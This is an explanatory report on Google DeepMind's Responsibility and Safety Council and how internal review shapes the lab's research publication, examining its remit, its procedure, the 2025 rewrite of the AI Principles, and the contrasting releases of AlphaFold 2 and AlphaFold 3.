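# Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council and its role in research publication

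## What review before publication means, and the lab it applies to

The Responsibility and Safety Council is an internal group at Google DeepMind, Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory. It reviews the lab's research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles, Google's published statement of how it will develop AI. Two senior executives chair the council. On its *Responsibility & Safety* web page, Google DeepMind describes the council's work as "advising and partnering" with research and product teams.

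Many people outside Google DeepMind build on the research it publishes, so it matters to them whether the council can do more than advise. AlphaFold 2, the lab's system for predicting protein shapes, has had more than 2 million users in 190 countries, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Sifted reported that Zeta Alpha, a search startup, credited DeepMind with 12% of the most-cited AI papers of 2022, ahead of Microsoft and Stanford.

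Outsiders also seem to be relying more on industry-funded papers, even as these become a smaller share of AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of AI papers with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020 and then fell by 14%, while the field's engagement with such papers kept growing. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found a similar fall at five AI conferences since a peak between 2018 and 2021. Neither result shows that companies are suppressing papers. The 2025 paper suggests that large companies now need the top conferences less to get cited, so they may have published some of the missing work elsewhere.

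In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on releasing research. TNW's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reported the reaction of Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a Norwegian startup that builds AI tools for science. She expected researchers across industries to have less access to the lab's work, and found it hard to imagine the lab releasing another AlphaFold so readily. Less than three months later, the lab began releasing a genetics model called AlphaGenome, which counts partly against her forecast.

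### How a result leaves the lab

A paper starts as an internal draft. Its authors get whatever approvals the company asks for, then post it as a preprint (a manuscript that anyone can read before peer review), submit it to a journal or conference, or do both. The company can also release code, which lets others repeat the work, and weights, the numbers a model has learned in training, which let others run the model on their own machines. Or it can keep the weights and offer only access to the model, usually through an API, an interface for sending queries to the company's servers. The company can release or withhold the paper, code, weights and access separately.

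Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, divide the choice into content (what the lab releases), timing (when) and distribution (to whom). The release of AlphaGenome, a model that takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how a mutation would affect gene regulation, involved all three. Avsec and Latysheva (2025), in *AlphaGenome*, announced it in June 2025 with a preprint and an API for non-commercial research, and promised to release the model itself later. The *Nature* paper and the model followed seven months later, in January 2026, by which time more than 3,000 scientists had used the API, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaGenome medical research model* (2026). Avsec and Latysheva gave no reason for the wait, which peer review, caution or commercial interests may explain.

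OpenAI had made this sort of partial release famous in February 2019, when it announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version over "concerns about malicious applications". Some researchers supported the decision, while others called it futile or a bid for publicity. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes another team that divided its release differently. The team published its paper with the dataset and the code for building the model, but for several months it gave the larger weights only to researchers who asked by email.

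A model can also become available before the document about it is published. British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over its late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of its general-purpose models. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), their letter asked Google to count a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, and to publish safety evaluations on a set timeline. Deciding whether to launch a model is separate from deciding whether to publish a paper, and different people may make the two decisions.

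Incomplete release is common, and caution is only one reason for it. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that few researchers always publish systems that others can run, or enough detail for a straightforward replication, and that the reasons are often practical or commercial. An outsider who finds the code missing can therefore infer very little about whether any reviewer objected.

### What a reviewer may do

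*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, defines pre-publication review as a strong norm or policy of holding informed and serious discussions about the ethical implications of publishing. The definition covers the discussion and leaves open what the reviewers may do after it, which is the part an author will care about. There are four possibilities, and a reviewer may hold one or several:

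- Advise. The reviewer gives an opinion, and the authors or their managers are free to ignore it.
- Require changes. The paper may go out only once the authors have cut, added or reworded something.
- Delay. The paper waits, either for a set period or until someone lifts the hold.
- Veto. The reviewer stops the publication outright.

Advice can strongly influence what a lab releases. Before DeepMind released AlphaFold's predictions, it consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields from biosecurity to human rights. TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind’s approach to AI safety* (2023) reports that DeepMind had considered leaving out the structures in which the system had low confidence, and kept them after the experts recommended doing so. The advice changed what biologists received, but the decision remained DeepMind's. When a lab follows a reviewer's recommendation, that alone does not show that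 the reviewer had any power beyond advice.

An employer's veto is also broader than a conference's, because an employer that refuses permission blocks publication at every venue. The 2021 survey mentions a conference that rejected four papers on ethical grounds after ethics advisers had looked at them, but their authors could still submit them elsewhere.

The four are harder to separate in practice than on paper. If a reviewer requires the authors to remove their main result, little is left to publish. A hold with no end date has the same effect as a veto, but nobody has to announce it. Even during a fixed hold, the authors can lose priority if a competitor publishes first. People also disagree about what counts as a long hold. Aaron Gokaslan, a critic of OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, objected that OpenAI took several months, while people who disclose software vulnerabilities often wait only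 about a month.

Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest assessing risk at the start of research, as medical ethics boards do, so that a lab can drop or monitor a dangerous line of work before it produces anything to withhold. The remit of Google DeepMind's council covers projects as well as research, so it could in principle affect what the lab publishes without handling a manuscript. A count of blocked papers would not measure that influence.

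### The grounds for using these powers

A reviewer acts on hazard grounds when others could use the result to cause harm. A recent example comes from Google Quantum AI, which is separate from Google DeepMind. In March 2026, Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, announced that a future quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous estimate, could break the cryptography that protects most blockchains. They withheld the quantum circuits behind the estimate and instead supplied a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim without learning how to carry it out. Within about two months, PostQuantum's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reported that others had reproduced the circuits. Sceptics of restricted release argue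 that somebody else will soon find the withheld result anyway. The usual reply is that a short head start still helps if defenders use it.

Commercial grounds apply when publication would help competitors. The main example at Google DeepMind is the set of new rules that the Financial Times reported in April 2025. According to Investing.com's summary, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), the rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals before publication.

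A company acts on reputational grounds when it withholds or rewords a result because it would be embarrassing. According to Sherwood News, researchers in the same newspaper report said the lab held back work in which Google's own models performed poorly. Such a paper could also drive customers away from Google, so a reviewer might object on both commercial and reputational grounds. Sherwood News adds that the lab held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. That case is harder to classify because the paper might help attackers, help OpenAI fix the weaknesses, or look like an attack on a rival.

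A reviewer's reason for withholding a paper matters mostly because hazard is the respectable reason and can be used to hide others. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) warned that people with a financial or social stake in a model could use the language of responsible release to suppress findings about its risks without being accused of censorship. Whittlestone and Ovadya had raised a similar worry a year earlier, and wanted established procedures so that labs could not cite misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. They also quote Google as saying in 2019 that it generally shares its research but first reviews the potential for abuse. The review weighs the scale of benefit against the downside, and considers the uniqueness of the result and the options for mitigation. These criteria all concern hazard and do not include competition or embarrassment, the grounds described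 in the 2025 press reports.

Outsiders can also check a decision of the first sort much more easily. Babbush and Neven told readers what they were leaving out and why, and gave them a way to test the claim they still made. When a lab embargoes a paper for commercial reasons, nobody outside it knows the paper exists.

### DeepMind, Google Brain and Gemini

DeepMind launched in London in 2010 to build general artificial intelligence. Google bought it in 2014 for an estimated $650 million, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*. DeepMind kept a good deal of distance from Google's products, and people inside the company typically saw it as a group working on ideas without direct application in them, Alba and Love (2023) wrote in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain*. Its best-known results in those years were AlphaGo,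 which beat the best human players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold.

Google had a second AI group of its own, Google Brain, which developed within Google Research and was closer to the rest of the company. Jeff Dean co-founded it in 2011, according to Cyprus Mail's *Google AI shake-up puts Greek Cypriot Hassabis in top science role* (2026). Google Research produced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, including those in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Anyone at Google who wanted to argue for withholding papers on commercial grounds could point out that a competitor had built its most successful product on a Google result.

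On 20 April 2023 Google merged the two groups as Google DeepMind, under DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, Demis Hassabis. In *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023), Hassabis told staff that the new unit needed to move faster and simplify its decision-making, and he set up a scientific board to oversee the progress and direction of research. Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also published a note that day, *Google DeepMind*, in which Pichai described the first big joint project as a series of powerful multimodal models. Those models became Gemini, which the merged lab builds and describes as processing text, images, video, audio and code.

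The merger therefore put researchers with a tradition of open publication in the same unit as the company's main AI product. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already changed its accounts to match, counting DeepMind among its corporate costs from 2023 rather than with its more speculative ventures. The lab has since gained a new head, in August 2026, after the changes that Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also reported a plan to move the lab's responsibility team of about 90 people to Google's global affairs organisation.

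### Three grades of evidence

Outsiders have three kinds of evidence about the council, which vary in reliability. One kind is company statements, made in Google's or Google DeepMind's own publications or by named executives. These are reliable on matters the company is willing to be held to, such as the council's existence and stated remit, but much less reliable on how often the council disagrees with anyone or what happens when it does.

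Press reports from unnamed sources can cover those matters, but readers cannot judge who is speaking. According to TNW, the Financial Times report relies on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, and Investing.com attributes the claim about reluctance to publish to three former ones. People who have left may hold a grudge or remember rules that have since changed. DeepMind's reply gives the reports some support, because it defended the changes as a balance between research and the company's strategic and competitive interests, which comes close to conceding that the changes took place.

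Neither TNW nor Investing.com connects the embargo or the extra approvals with the Responsibility and Safety Council. There is only weak reason to infer that the council is delaying papers because it reviews research, since a manager or a product executive could also impose an embargo. The phrase "advising and partnering" may suggest that the council has no veto, but this is also an inference, since a company may describe a body by its everyday work and leave out powers it rarely uses.

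Few witnesses are named, and one likely reason is a clause in British contracts that bars Google DeepMind staff for life from criticising the company. Two researchers who had resigned over Google's military work drew attention to the clause in October 2026. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, had signed his agreement in 2024, before the Financial Times report, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. An executive then told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and the company dropped the lifetime term for new hires. Existing contracts did not change, and current employees still spoke to The Washington Post anonymously because they feared action by the company, as NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reported. British law voids such terms where they would stop a worker from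 disclosing crimes, legal breaches or dangers to health and safety, but it would probably not protect a scientist who criticised a six-month embargo placed on their paper for competitive reasons.

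## Who sits on the council and what it reviews

Google DeepMind has named only two of the council's members, its co-chairs. In March 2026 they were Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president for responsibility. Ibrahim manages day-to-day operations and previously worked at Intel, the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins and the online-teaching company Coursera, according to TIME's *Lila Ibrahim*. King leads the responsibility team, which Google has since made plans to move. Both chairs therefore have other duties in the organisation whose work they review.

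The other seats rotate among senior leaders from across the lab's teams and functions, according to Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), which answered the British government's questions about the safety of the most capable models. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, call the council a panel of senior experts from the lab. Neither description mentions anyone from outside the company.

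Rotating the council's members stops one group from controlling the reviews for years, but it also brings in people who are new to the evidence. Before the first Gemini release, the council met to learn about the tests the model would go through, so that the senior leaders on it could interpret the results.

The company has not published a voting rule, minutes or a count of cases, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two chairs can decide a matter without the other members, whether members step aside when their own projects come up, or how often the council recommends against anything. Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2025) counts more than 300 research papers on responsibility and safety, but that figure measures what researchers produced, not how many papers the council saw.

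### The published remit

The published description of the council has barely changed since 2024. Belias, the lab's head of product policy and partnerships, gave an early version in a September 2024 slide deck, *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI*. The slides describe the same remit as the company's web page, using the same verbs, but do not name any chairs.

*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, April 2025) names both chairs, gives King's title as senior director of responsibility, and calls the council an "internal review group". It also describes the council's role more narrowly, as working with the AGI Safety Council to evaluate research, projects and collaborations on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. The AGI Safety Council is a separate group, led by lab co-founder Shane Legg,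 that deals with extreme risks from future systems. The narrower description probably reflects the post's subject, because by March 2026 Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page again described the council as reviewing all of the lab's research.

That page lists King as a vice president, which suggests a promotion, and its summary of the lab's general approach adds security to responsibility and safety. It also describes the review group as "longstanding", which makes sense only if the company counts the committee that reviewed DeepMind's projects before the 2023 merger. The company had already counted that committee in October 2023, six months after the merger, when it told the British government that the council had met regularly for more than five years.

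All three versions include the phrase "on our highest impact work", which leaves it unclear how much the council reviews. The council may evaluate everything and advise more closely on the most important projects, or it may review only those projects. The second reading is more plausible for papers, since a panel of executives could hardly read every manuscript from a large research lab. But this is an inference, and the company has not said how it selects cases.

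### How a project reaches the council

Google DeepMind has not published the council's procedure, but its 2023 response to the British government and several job adverts describe most of the steps. The adverts survive as copies on recruitment sites, which may have shortened them, but the copies list the same relevant duties.

A review starts with the Responsible Development and Innovation team, whose staff work with researchers across the lab to find out whether a proposed model or update poses ethical or safety risks. If it might, the staff and the model's developers complete a standard analysis called the Ethics and Safety Assessment. It describes the risks and benefits, how each might come about, and how the developers intend to reduce the risks. The staff update the assessment at several points as the model develops, sometimes with help from outside experts. A model that the staff judge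 harmless at the start may receive no further review.

The staff then take the assessment to the council. Google's advert *Research Strategist, Emerging Impacts Team, DeepMind*, which was in circulation in June 2026, lists "frequently presenting project assessments" to the council as a duty. The strategist also leads ethics and safety reviews, joins model teams early to consider the effects on society, and runs workshops and outside consultations. Google asked for eight years of experience in AI ethics and safety and offered $252,000 to $275,000 a year, so it appears to want people senior enough to disagree with executives. A similar advert from April 2026, *Emerging Impacts Manager, Responsible Development and Innovation, DeepMind*, lists the same duties towards the council. Its title includes the name of the team that did this work in 2023, which is some reason to read the older account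 together with the newer adverts.

Somebody else presents the researchers' project, and it is unclear from the adverts whether the researchers attend, see the assessment beforehand or may reply to it. Researchers would want to do all three if a summary made their work look dangerous.

The council considers the assessment and any test results, then recommends whether to go ahead with developing or deploying the model, or what safety and ethics conditions to attach to continuing. Meanwhile, the developers work on safeguards with other teams. In 2023 the lab said the council "makes recommendations", a phrase that leaves open who may reject them.

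The council can also ask for unplanned work. Weidinger and colleagues report that reviews of early multimodal models showed a need to better measure discrimination when a model takes in one kind of material, such as an image, and produces another, such as text. Researchers at the lab then adopted and developed new tests. The lab also credits the council with helping to prompt SynthID, its tool for watermarking AI-generated material.

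Some of the lab's ethical decisions happen outside the council. When the Gemini safety tests involved human participants, a Human Behavioural Research Committee checked the arrangements for their well-being. The Responsible Development and Innovation team also writes general guidelines that research and governance teams follow, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Ethics and Safety Policy Researcher*, another job advert. These guidelines may lead a researcher to change a project before anyone considers sending it for review. The same team has also supported the AGI Safety Council. Google DeepMind's *AGI Safety Manager*, an advert from May 2024, was for someone to manage that council's operation.

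Almost all of this evidence is about models. The British government had asked about models, so the lab's answer described how it reviews them. A paper on a new training method, with no model to release, could go through the same review, a shorter one, or none.

### What the technical reports add

Some of the technical reports that Google publishes with many of its models describe what the council receives. For the first Gemini models, the Responsible Development and Innovation team wrote impact assessments and the council reviewed them, according to *Gemini* (2023). The assessments considered benefits, such as quicker summaries of long documents, and a wide range of risks: violent or sexual output, harm to children, misuse for surveillance, and effects on the environment and the economy. A central Google team, not the council, assessed the products built on the models, including the Gemini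 Advanced chatbot.

The council also sees the results of assurance evaluations, which are tests that a group outside the development team runs on data it has kept from the developers. *Imagen 3* (2024), the report on an image generator, gives examples. The testers had the model produce 100 images for each of 140 professions and sorted the people by apparent skin tone, gender and age. The three lightest steps on a ten-step scale of skin tones accounted for 59% of the results, down from 71% for the previous model, Imagen 2. Where the testers were confident about gender, 36% of the images showed people who appeared female, up from 30%. The testers also tried to use the model for fraud and other deception, and found no evidence that it offered attackers anything dangerous beyond what existing tools did.

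These results show that the model was less biased than its predecessor and no more dangerous than what was already available, although it still favoured men and lighter skin. Google released it, so whoever made the decision considered the improvement good enough. The report does not record whether any council member argued for waiting.

It is also unclear whether the council itself makes release decisions. According to *Imagen 3*, it reviews a model's performance before launch "to make release decisions". This is stronger than the company's usual language, but it could mean either that the council decides or that its review helps others decide. A year later, *Gemini 2.5* (2025) described the council as informing release decisions, which fits the weaker reading. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) says that a different body, the lab's Launch Review forum, approves model releases.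 Either the council's role shrank between 2024 and 2026, or *Imagen 3* described it loosely.

*Gemini 2.5* is also the clearest of these reports on timing. The council first reviews early ethics and safety assessments of a model's new capabilities, while the developers can still act on its feedback, and then reviews the assurance results before release. Its early comments could matter more, since a model is easier to change before it is finished and has a launch date.

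Three Google reports on models with released weights do not mention the council in the passages that assess the risk of release, though one might expect it to feature most prominently there because the company cannot take the weights back. *Gemma* (2024), the report on the first of this family of models, calls the release irreversible and argues that it will have a negligible effect on overall AI risk, given the larger systems already accessible. *Gemma 2* (2024) and *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) make much the same argument for their own models. All three attribute the judgement to an unspecified "we". The council may still have reviewed these models, since a company need not list every internal review in a report.

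A technical report is a research publication, and the council could have views on what a report should contain. But none of these passages describes the council reading a report before publication. They support the claim that the council reviews models, but contain almost no information about manuscripts.

### The AI Principles as a standard

From 2018 until February 2025, the AI Principles, the council's stated test, had two parts. The first listed seven objectives: AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available only for uses that fit the other objectives. The second listed four areas in which Google would not design or deploy AI: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose contravenes widely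 accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The list's prohibitions were not absolute. Google could proceed with a technology that carried a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The ban on weapons covered technologies whose principal purpose or implementation was to injure people or directly facilitate injury, which arguably left out a general-purpose model that an army also used for paperwork or planning. Employees of the company that wanted to do the work had to interpret every entry.

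In February 2025 Google rewrote its AI Principles and removed the listed prohibitions on weapons and surveillance. The council's published remit stayed the same. Two months later Dragan and colleagues still described review "against our AI Principles", the phrase Belias had used before the rewrite.

Suppose staff bring the council a project that would let a model follow individual people through many hours of video. In 2024, a member could have objected that the project fell within a barred area, and its supporters would have had to explain why it did not. After the rewrite, the member has no published prohibition to cite and must persuade colleagues that the harm outweighs the benefit. The council might reach the same conclusion either way. But an objection is easier to defeat when it depends on a majority sharing the member's estimate of the harm than when it rests on a rule, particularly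 if the project is valuable to the company.

Outsiders also lost a way to check the company's conduct. A journalist who learned of a weapons project in 2024 could compare it with a specific public promise. Showing that a company has weighed risks and benefits wrongly is much harder, especially when it does not publish its assessment.

The rewrite probably changed less for most projects, because few AI models are weapons and the assessments had always weighed risks against benefits. The lab also has more detailed rules, such as its safety policies for Gemini, which cover child sexual abuse material, hate speech, harassment and instructions for making weapons. The company uses these policies to judge whether a model is ready to launch, and they can remain in force whatever happens to the Principles. The pledges Belias listed in 2024 against using the lab's technology for lethal autonomous weapons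 can too, although the council's published test does not mention them.

A more general problem is that Google writes the Principles the council applies and can change them. The council can find that a project breaks the Principles, but it has no stated role in judging whether they are adequate. If Google permits something it used to forbid, a council that applies the Principles correctly will approve it.

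The Principles also fit papers less well than products. Google described them in 2023 as a guide to product development and a way to assess AI applications, and the old prohibitions applied to designing and deploying AI. Someone who publishes a method for tracking people has not deployed it, though others may soon do so. A reviewer can still apply the Principles by asking what readers would do with the paper, but that amounts to reviewing it for hazards.

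Neither the seven objectives of 2018 nor the review criteria Google gave in 2019 mention competitors or embarrassment, so a council that delayed a paper to protect Gemini's lead would have been going beyond its published criteria. The objective about scientific standards was easier to misuse. A reviewer who disliked a paper's conclusions could have cited that objective to ask for more experiments, and the authors would have had trouble telling whether the request was sincere.

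## The committee before the merger, and the two AlphaFold releases

Before the 2023 merger, DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee did roughly what the council now does for Google DeepMind. Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues (2022) wrote in *How our principles helped define AlphaFold’s release* that the committee met every two weeks to evaluate "projects, papers, and collaborations". The council's published remit has "research" in place of "papers". The change may mean nothing, since research includes papers, but the older wording is better evidence of manuscript review than anything in the council's remit. With about 26 meetings a year, the committee is unlikely to have reviewed every paper, and Kavukcuoglu and colleagues did not explain how it chose which ones to review.

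The committee's rotating members included machine-learning researchers, ethicists, safety experts, engineers, security experts and policy staff. The company has since described the council's members as senior leaders. Either the group became more senior after the merger, or the company described similar people by rank instead of occupation. DeepMind did not name a chair in 2022, and neither did TNW when it interviewed Lila Ibrahim about the committee in June 2023. Ibrahim may have been the chair, since she co-wrote the 2022 post and now co-chairs the council, but this is a guess.

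According to Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, the members regularly found ways to extend a technology's benefits, suggested areas of research and applications "to change or slow", and picked out projects that needed more outside advice, all of which are advisory tasks. DeepMind also had its own Operating Principles, which contained six commitments, including one to share knowledge responsibly, and four areas it would not pursue. Those four areas closely matched the prohibitions in Google's AI Principles at the time. A committee with such a list would presumably have had to refuse something eventually, but Kavukcuoglu and colleagues gave no example.

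Colin Murdoch, then DeepMind's chief business officer, said in 2022 that the company needed to be able to review projects when they start. He was answering a question about the lessons of the Royal Free case, in which DeepMind had received patient records from a London hospital trust, according to IoT World Today's *AI Summit 2022* (2022).

*Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024) also calls the committee by the council's name. It says the council had worked closely with researchers since before the first AlphaFold release in 2021. However, DeepMind was still using the committee's name in September 2022.

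### AlphaFold 2

The fullest public account of a review concerns AlphaFold 2. In 2020 DeepMind's researchers were preparing for CASP, an assessment held every two years in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have only just worked out. When they realised that AlphaFold might solve the problem, the company began asking how the system could speed up biology, what unintended consequences it might have, and how to share it responsibly. Many of the answers were beyond its own expertise, so it consulted the 30 or more outside experts.

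DeepMind was cautious at first about accidental and deliberate harm. Some proteins are poisonous and others help viruses enter cells, so a tool that predicts their shapes might conceivably help somebody make a weapon. After talking to the experts, the company concluded that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins, because many practical barriers remained. It also concluded that it would have to assess later advances carefully. Many of the experts argued strongly for free and widespread access.

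The general worry was reasonable. TIME reported in 2022 that researchers at a drug discovery company had found that small changes to their algorithm could make it generate toxic molecules like the nerve agent VX. Hassabis told reporters that year that the assessment of the AlphaFold database had found "the benefits far outweigh any risks", and that DeepMind had made some adjustments.

The Institutional Review Committee then "endorsed" a set of releases. DeepMind published two papers in *Nature* with open-source code, and soon afterwards added an online notebook where anyone could enter a protein sequence and get a predicted structure. It also set up a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute, a public body. The first predictions in the database included every protein in the human body, and it grew to more than 200 million structures. Its designers clearly marked which parts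 of each prediction were reliable, because biologists had told DeepMind they needed to know when to use another method. The experts had also worried that richer fields would benefit most, so DeepMind partnered with groups working on neglected diseases.

Most of the advice that DeepMind reported encouraged it to release more. DeepMind kept the low-confidence predictions it had considered leaving out, and added labels and support. Review can therefore expand a release as well as restrict it. But AlphaFold 2 is a poor test of the committee's power to veto a release, because the experts, the researchers and the committee all wanted to go ahead.

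The account has other weaknesses. Its authors included senior figures at DeepMind, and they wrote it after the release had become a celebrated success, when they knew of no misuse. They mentioned no disagreement within the committee. They also called AlphaFold more complex than most of the lab's research projects, so an ordinary paper probably received much less attention.

### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and many drugs. In the developers' own tests, it accurately predicted 76% of interactions between proteins and small molecules, compared with 52% for the best earlier software (Kahn, 2024, *Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reveal AI able to predict large swathes*). Many medicines are small molecules, so the improvement was valuable to Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that Alphabet had launched in 2021. Isomorphic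 developed the model jointly with Google DeepMind and already had partnerships with the drug makers Eli Lilly and Novartis.

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) appeared in *Nature* on 8 May 2024 without the model's code or weights. It included pseudocode, an outline of the algorithms that a computer cannot run. The company opened a free web server for non-commercial research, then changed the release six months later.

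| | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | AlphaFold 3, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Open source | Pseudocode only | Public, for non-commercial use |
| Weights | Downloadable | Withheld | On request, for non-commercial use |
| Access without running the model | Database and online notebook | Server with a limit of 10 predictions a day | Server with a restricted choice of molecules |

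Pushmeet Kohli, who led Google DeepMind's science work and was an author of the paper, gave the clearest reason. He told *Nature*'s journalists that the lab had to balance access for scientists against "not compromising Isomorphic’s ability to pursue commercial drug discovery", as The Decoder (2024) reported. The restrictions fit this commercial reason well, because users of the server could not enter new drug-like molecules, which is what a rival drug company would most want to do.

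There is weaker evidence that the company restricted AlphaFold 3 because of safety risks. Griffin and colleagues concluded that the model "can be safely released" and did not materially increase risk compared with structure prediction tools already available. By then the company had consulted more than 50 experts in fields from virology to national security. It blocked a small number of viral protein sequences on the server, but Griffin and colleagues presented this as a trial of safeguards for more powerful future models.

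If AlphaFold 3 added so little risk, it is hard to see why the lab would have needed to withhold the code for safety. One possible reason is that Griffin and colleagues were defending a release through a server and did not separately assess what would happen if anyone could download the weights, so some of the experts may have been comfortable only with the server. Kahn's article mentions the web-only access straight after the experts' conclusions about bioweapons, but he did not quote anyone at either company giving biosecurity as the reason for it.

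In September 2023, eight months before AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind published AlphaMissense, a model for understanding rare genetic diseases, in *Science* along with its code. It disclosed in the paper that it had withheld parts of the model to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications". The lab's responsible AI team and an unnamed outside biosafety expert assessed that decision, according to an opinion article in Undark that drew on reporting by MIT Technology Review. The article argued that Google DeepMind should have been equally open about AlphaFold 3 if it really had biosecurity concerns. That seems right, and the lab's silence makes the commercial explanation more likely.

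### The scientists' letter and the journal's reply

Ten scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, wrote an open letter to *Nature*'s editors, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, which more than 1,000 people had signed by the end of May. They accepted that companies may profit from their innovations, but objected to a company having the prestige of a scientific paper without letting others reproduce the results. They wrote that ten predictions a day were too few to check the AlphaFold 3 paper's broad claims, and that nobody could test its claims about new drug-like molecules at all. Turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and even then researchers might be unable to confirm that it matched the original.

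One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code, but never received it. He told the editors that publishing without it would be a mistake, and they did not show him the revised paper before it appeared, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*. *Nature*, like Google DeepMind's internal reviewers, was therefore unable or unwilling to make the lab release the code.

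*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code after weighing many factors, including "the potential implications for biosecurity" (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind protein*, 2024). She was describing the journal's general practice and did not say that biosecurity had decided this case. The journal's editors added in an editorial that private money funds most of the world's research, that most of this work never reaches a peer-reviewed journal, and that editors should therefore engage with companies.

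The editorial's argument would be strong if the only alternative to an incomplete paper were no paper. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist at Columbia University, saw a double standard in the argument, because journals expect academics to supply their code. Within about a week of publication, after more than 500 people had signed the letter, the companies promised to release the model and its weights for academic use within six months. This also weakened the editors' case, because if the signatories could get that promise in a few days, *Nature* could probably have got it before agreeing to publish.

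Google DeepMind kept the promise on 11 November 2024, according to an update to its *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules* (2024). Researchers can now download the code to run the model but must apply for the weights. According to Google's *AlphaFold 3* request form, applicants must give accurate personal information, and Google grants access at its "sole discretion" and replies in two or three working days. Only non-commercial organisations, such as universities, public bodies and news organisations, may use the weights, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024).

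The ban on commercial use protects Isomorphic but would do little to stop a terrorist. Google could use individual approval to turn away dangerous applicants or competitors, and an outsider who sees only the form cannot tell which it had in mind.

### Who decided

Griffin and colleagues wrote that Google DeepMind's council reviewed the Ethics and Safety Assessment for AlphaFold 3 and "provided further feedback on the release". They did not say what the feedback was, whether it concerned the code, or whether anyone acted on it.

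Nobody has publicly identified who decided to withhold the code. The council might have recommended it, Isomorphic's executives might have insisted on it because their company had the most to lose, or Hassabis, as chief executive of both companies, might have decided himself. Kohli's explanation suggests that the likely motive was to protect Isomorphic's interests, but it doesn't establish who made the decision. If the council did ask for the restrictions, it either had an undisclosed concern about hazards or went beyond its published criteria.

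The people who explained the safety reviews in public had also built the models. Kohli co-wrote the AlphaFold 3 paper, the 2022 post about the committee and the 2024 biosecurity post. John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, also co-wrote the biosecurity post. They knew the technology very well, but an account by a reviewer with no stake in the release would be more persuasive, and the company has not published one.

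The two cases show that internal review at the lab can accompany a change in the form of a release while the paper still goes ahead. For AlphaFold 2, there is reasonable evidence that advice caused some of the changes, because DeepMind named a choice that it reversed. For AlphaFold 3, there is no such evidence that the council's advice caused changes, and the best-documented cause of a change is the public protest. Both papers were published, so neither case can show what happens when a reviewer wants to stop one.

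Isomorphic's need to protect its work from rivals explains the decline in openness between the two AlphaFold releases at least as well as the merger does, and DeepMind had held back code long before the merger. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's article pointed out that DeepMind never released the code for its chess program AlphaZero, and that enthusiasts had to rebuild it from the published description. Another reader replied that the enthusiasts' version had since overtaken the original.

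### Science models since AlphaFold 3

Google has disclosed less about internal review in its more recent publications on its biology models than it did in the two AlphaFold posts. The *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* give organisations access to the genetics model's weights at Google's "sole discretion", the phrase it had used for AlphaFold 3. The phrase does not specify who exercises that discretion or on what grounds.

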